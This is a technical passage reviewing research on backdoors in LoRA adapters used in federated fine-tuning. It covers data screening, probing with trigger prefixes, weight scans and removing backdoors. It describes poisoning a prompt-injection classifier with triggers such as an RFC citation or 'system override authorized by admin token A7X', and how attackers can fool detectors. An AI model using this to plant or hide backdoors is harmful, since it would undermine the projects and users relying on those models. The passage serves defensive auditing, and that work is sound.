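Dogani and colleagues see a trade-off for attackers between a strong backdoor and a harmless-looking report. But in the first row, the detector was close to guessing and the backdoor still worked more than half the time. The trade-off also needs an explanation, since a false report alone would not change the update or its success rate. The trade-off protects a project only if the update has to match the report.

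They propose to enforce this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a client show that its list is correct without revealing its update. In their prototype, a client took about 4 seconds to produce the proof and the server took 0.9 seconds to check it. The prototype handled 32 private values, while a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million. The proof also does not show whether the client trained on clean data.

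### What the positions reveal

A list of positions shows the server which layers and parameters a client's data changed most. To hide this, clients can replace each position with a code computed from the position, a secret key the clients share, and the round number. The same position gives the same code for every client in a round, so the server can count overlaps without knowing which parameters the codes refer to.

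The server still learns which clients resemble one another, which can be sensitive when similarity reflects a shared type of patient or customer. The protection also depends on every client keeping the key secret. If one client passes it to the server, the server can compute the code for each of the 4.2 million positions and read everyone's lists. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge this collusion risk and leave it to future work. Their proof prototype also reveals the positions to the server, so it doesn't yet combine the two protections.

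### Poison spread over most clients

Every filter in this section relies on differences between clients. When most honest clients hold some of the same poisoned data, their updates all contain the backdoor and there is no clean majority to compare them with. Zhao and colleagues tested this case in *ProtegoFed*, published in March 2026, by adding defences to the 25-client runs described earlier, in which every client is honest but holds poisoned examples. The success rates on WebQA, in per cent, were:

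| Trigger | No defence | Krum | FreqFed | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense token | 98 | 97 | 98 | 0 |
| Inserted sentence | 95 | 98 | 99 | 0 |
| Composite | 21 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Bible style | 92 | 94 | 93 | 0 |

Across four datasets and four triggers, FreqFed left the backdoor's success rate above 90 per cent in 13 of the 16 combinations. ProtegoFed reduced it to zero in all 16 because it screens the training examples instead of the updates.

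Screening happens once, before training. Each client computes the gradient of every training example with respect to one small B matrix in the model's last layer, then splits it into low- and high-frequency components, as FreqFed does with updates. Poisoned examples all train the model to give the same answer, so their gradients tend to group together. The client clusters its examples and sends the server only the centre of the largest cluster.

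A client with too few examples, or with mostly poisoned ones, can pick the wrong cluster. The server therefore clusters the centres from all the clients and returns the centre of the main group. Each client adds this point to its own examples, clusters them again and trains only on the cluster that contains it. In a hard test, 60 per cent of the clients, split between two attackers with different triggers, had a poison rate of 70 per cent. The screening found 99 per cent of the poisoned examples with the server's help and 11 per cent without it.

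In the 16 main combinations, ProtegoFed found between 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples. It also discarded some clean examples, which made up about a quarter of the discards in the worst of these runs and close to half on one dataset when the poison was spread very unevenly. When the data contained no poison, the screening lowered accuracy by less than one point on all four datasets. The screening took about 13 seconds in total and saved more time than that in later rounds, because the clients had less data to train on.

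The method fails when poisoned examples from one source outnumber clean ones on every client. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack designed to avoid detection, in which one trigger led to four different answers. The screening found only 62 per cent of those examples, but the backdoor succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time even without a defence. The failure of this attack is weak evidence that others designed to avoid detection would fail.

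ProtegoFed also relies on clients to discard the poisoned examples they find, which a malicious client won't do. When 40 per cent of clients were malicious and sent misleading centres, the honest clients still found 99.5 per cent of their own poisoned examples, but the backdoor in the shared model succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Adding FreqFed cut that success rate to zero, while FreqFed alone left it at about 98 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tested the combination only on evenly split data, on which FreqFed had already worked for Zhao, Hu and Liu.

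## Testing the finished adapter for a hidden trigger

At the end of a project, the auditor may have only the final shared adapter to examine, because secure aggregation hid the clients' updates or nobody kept them. The planted-backdoor runs described earlier measure how vulnerable the project's settings are, but they can't show whether somebody else planted a backdoor with a trigger the auditor doesn't know. Accuracy on ordinary inputs will usually look normal even if somebody did.

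Dao and colleagues class defences that start from the averaged model as post-aggregation. Their example, adding noise to weaken a backdoor, doesn't reveal whether there was one. Most of the evidence on detecting backdoors comes from research on public model hubs, where users download LoRA adapters that strangers trained. Those users face much the same problem, but each adapter in the studies below came from a single trainer rather than from averaging many clients' adapters.

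### How far a trigger spreads

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, to label user prompts as benign or as injection attacks, which try to override an AI system's instructions. The adapters had rank 16 and the clean training set had 546 examples. To plant a backdoor, Lelle added injection attacks that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and carried the label "benign". (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.)

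The trigger worked on under 2 per cent of test attacks with 10 poisoned examples and on all of them with 25, which is 4.4 per cent of the enlarged training set, although the paper reports 4.2. Between 15 and 24 examples, average success rose from 31 to 94 per cent, and results often varied widely between random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7 per cent for both the clean adapter and the one trained with 25 poisoned examples. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model was easier to backdoor, reaching 96 per cent success with 15 examples.

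Lelle then put 42 different prefixes in front of the test attacks. The table shows how often an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples classified the attacks as benign.

| Prefix | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| A different RFC, with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another standard (such as ISO 27001), with a section number | 17% |
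| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, not to citations of technical standards in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation. It develops as the backdoor gets stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the trained trigger worked 53 per cent of the time, while other RFCs with section numbers worked only 26 per cent of the time.

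The token that matters can differ between models. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, the backdoor responded mainly to the word "per" instead. In the two adapters with a strong backdoor, prefixes beginning with those letters activated it 84 to 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for other prefixes. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity" also worked, because Llama splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with the same "per". Lelle can't yet explain why the two models differ.

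In Qwen, no single token was key to the effect of a longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Changing the verb or the final code left most of the effect intact, but prefixes from every other category succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time.

An auditor who suspects a particular phrase should test many variants of it, changing the numbers, replacing words and trying each part separately. A generic list of official-looking citations is much less useful. Testing the Qwen adapter with such a list would have revealed little unless the list included an RFC.

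### Probing with a list of prefixes

Lelle built a detector from such a list. It places each of 21 prefixes before the test attacks and records r_p, the share of attacks that the model calls benign with prefix p. It then computes two scores, the mean of all the r_p and the gap between the highest one and that mean:

gap = max(r_p) − mean(r_p)

A large gap between the highest rate and the mean means that one prefix has an effect the others lack, while a high mean means that many prefixes work. For the adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 0.53 and the mean was 0.09, a gap of 0.44. The clean adapter's gap was 0.02.

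The main test used four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the clean adapters, so none of them counted as backdoored.

| Prefixes in the list | Backdoors found by the gap | Backdoors found by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger removed, other RFCs kept | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
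| All RFCs removed | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

All the missed adapters were trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples, so their backdoors worked only part of the time. Detection was worse for the "system override" trigger when the list contained nothing similar to it. The three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031, which did not separate them from a clean adapter with a gap of 0.029, even though their backdoors succeeded 67 to 90 per cent of the time. The mean worked slightly better and clearly flagged two of the three.

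The thresholds are fragile because they rest on four clean adapters. If a fifth is like the others, it has about a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all of them. The gap threshold of 0.025 is less than two test attacks out of 60, so a clean adapter that mislabels two attacks after one prefix and almost none after the rest will exceed it. The clean adapter in the "system override" experiment did exceed it, with a gap of 0.031 on the full list. The same thresholds correctly sorted the seven 7-billion-parameter adapters and four Llama adapters that Lelle tried. A project that uses this method should set its own thresholds with more clean runs and several hundred test prompts.

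The classifier was also easier to audit because it had only two possible answers, so an auditor who didn't know the attacker's target could test both. In a model that writes free text, the attacker's target could be any output, so the auditor has to look for a phrase, link or refusal that recurs across unrelated prompts when a certain prefix is present.

Automatic search might reduce the need for guesswork. Lelle adapted Neural Cleanse, which searches for inputs that flip a model's answer, and the adapted method separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones without error. Lelle describes those backdoors as fully established, but they used 15 poisoned examples, which gave only 31 per cent success in the earlier runs. The test may therefore have been harder than Lelle suggests, though six adapters are too few to show how reliable the search is.

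### Scanning the weights

A weight scan can check an adapter without knowing the trigger or running the model. Lelle computed the norm of BA for each of the 196 adapted matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's size, and used the standard deviation across matrices as the adapter's score. At 1.5 billion parameters, every backdoored adapter scored above every clean one, but the lowest backdoored score was 1 per cent above the highest clean score. At 7 billion parameters, the scan had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, because the random seed affected the score more than the poisoning did. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

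Poisoning changed the norms most in the feed-forward layers, and a separate test suggested that the backdoor depended on those layers. When Lelle replaced the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in four layers with those of a clean adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73 to 3 per cent. Many federated projects adapt only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, where the norms changed less.

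In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) scanned only the attention matrices of one layer. For each of three model families, they computed five statistics on each of four matrices and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier sorted all 100 test adapters correctly. The norm was one of the weakest statistics, while measures of how strongly the update concentrates in a few directions did much better. Lelle found nearly the reverse, so neither kind of statistic is a reliable sign of a backdoor on every model. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the perfect scores don't show how well the classifiers would detect a new trigger.

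In the largest study of weight scans, *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The network's input is the product BA for every adapted matrix, which is more than a billion values for Llama-2-7B with adapters on the query and value matrices. A convolutional layer compresses this input, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

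On Llama-2-7B, the classifier's accuracy was between 98 and 100 per cent across 11 combinations of dataset and trigger, and 97 per cent when it had only 100 labelled adapters to train on. Those adapters have to come from the same base model as the adapter being tested, because a model with matrices of another size needs a new classifier.

A classifier that detects backdoored adapters has to be trained on attacks similar to those it will face. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on one type of trigger and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50 and 64 per cent in 11 of 12 pairings, where guessing would score 50. The AUC in those pairings was between 0.66 and 0.97, so the classifier often ranked backdoored adapters as more suspicious than clean ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. A modified version trained on three types of trigger reached 90 to 95 per cent accuracy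 on the fourth.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who alter an adapter's weights to fool the classifier, and concluded that evasion severely damages the adapter. Their strongest alterations greatly weakened the backdoor, but some milder ones fooled the classifier 65 per cent of the time while the backdoor still worked 79 per cent of the time and clean accuracy stayed at 97 per cent. A clean verdict is therefore weak evidence that an adapter has no backdoor if the attacker can train a similar classifier.

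A federated project would struggle to produce the labelled examples. To get 100 averaged adapters, ten clients would have to complete 100 projects, which at 30 rounds per project is 30,000 sessions of local training.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) instead measures how far an adapter moves the direction inside the model that is associated with refusing requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, five kinds of backdoored adapter moved this direction much further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. The check needs no trigger, but a single clean adapter can't show how far honest training on, say, medical records would move the same direction.

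### Removing a backdoor that further training restores

An auditor who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger may try to remove it anyway. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested one way of doing this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with rank-8 adapters. The backdoor made the model answer with a malicious command. For each adapted matrix, they ran 12 ordinary instructions with and without various added endings and found the direction u, a vector of length 1, in which the adapter's output changed most. They then removed that direction from B:

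B′ = (I − uuᵀ) B

If u is (1, 0), for example, this sets the first row of B to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Across 20 endings, the backdoor's success rate fell from 60.4 per cent to zero on 240 test prompts, and from 70.3 per cent to zero on a set of 1,000.

Fu and Gao then merged the repaired adapter into the model, attached a new one, and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows the success rate on 12 test prompts after each pass over those examples.

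| Starting model | Before training | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, then repaired | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The repaired model relearned the backdoor in one pass, while the base model needed two. During the first pass, the repaired model's average loss on the poisoned examples was 0.40, compared with 2.27 for the base model. The repair in *LoRA-Patch* failed the same test, with the backdoor's success rate rising from zero to 100 per cent in one pass. When Fu and Gao removed six directions from both A and B, the success rate was still zero after the first pass, but the model relearned the backdoor on the second, as the base model did.

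The experiment shows that a model with a measured success rate of zero can be quicker to backdoor again than one that was never attacked. It doesn't show that honest training revives a suppressed backdoor, because the five examples were poisoned. If training will continue while a malicious client is still in the project or honest clients still hold poisoned data, a success rate of zero at release doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, and the auditor should repeat the tests after each later stage of training. If the project kept an adapter from before the attack, restoring it avoids the problem.

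The repair can't serve as a detection test either. Harmless endings such as "thank you" revealed almost the same direction as the real trigger, because the adapter's strongest direction dominates its response to any added text. Removing that direction also damages clean adapters. Fu and Gao trained one to give short replies, and the repair raised their average length from 56 characters to 119, closer to the base model's 141. The repair also failed on one of the models they tested, Spark-X2.6-4B, lowering the backdoor's success rate only from 17.5 to 16.2 per cent.

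### What averaging may change

Lelle, Sun and colleagues, and Fu and Gao all tested single adapters, so applying their results to an average of many clients' adapters requires inference. Averaging may leave a backdoor that works only part of the time, especially after a short attack. Lelle's probes missed backdoors of this kind when the probe list had no prefix close to the trigger.

Honest clients could also narrow the trigger. If their correctly labeled records often cite RFCs, their training will teach the shared adapter that an RFC citation alone doesn't affect the label. The full trigger phrase might still work while its variants stop working, which would make the backdoor harder to find by probing. Malicious clients that use different phrases could broaden the trigger if the phrases share a key token, because their updates would partly reinforce each other.

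A weight-scan threshold based on single adapters can be too high for an averaged one. Suppose ten clients, one of them malicious, each make a change of length 1, and the changes are at right angles to one another. The average has length 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the malicious client's contribution has length 0.1. If the malicious client pushes in the same direction every round while honest changes are random, the backdoor part grows to 0.1T after T rounds and the honest part to about 0.3√T, so the two are equal after about nine rounds. A backdoor from a short attack could therefore be harder to see in the weights of an averaged adapter than in the malicious client's own. In practice honest clients also share a task, so their changes partly add up and may hide the backdoor for longer.

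Unlike someone who downloads a stranger's adapter, a federated project can use the clean runs from the earlier procedure to set thresholds for both probes and weight scans. But if honest clients unknowingly hold poisoned examples, those runs will contain the backdoor too, and comparing them with the finished adapter will not reveal it.
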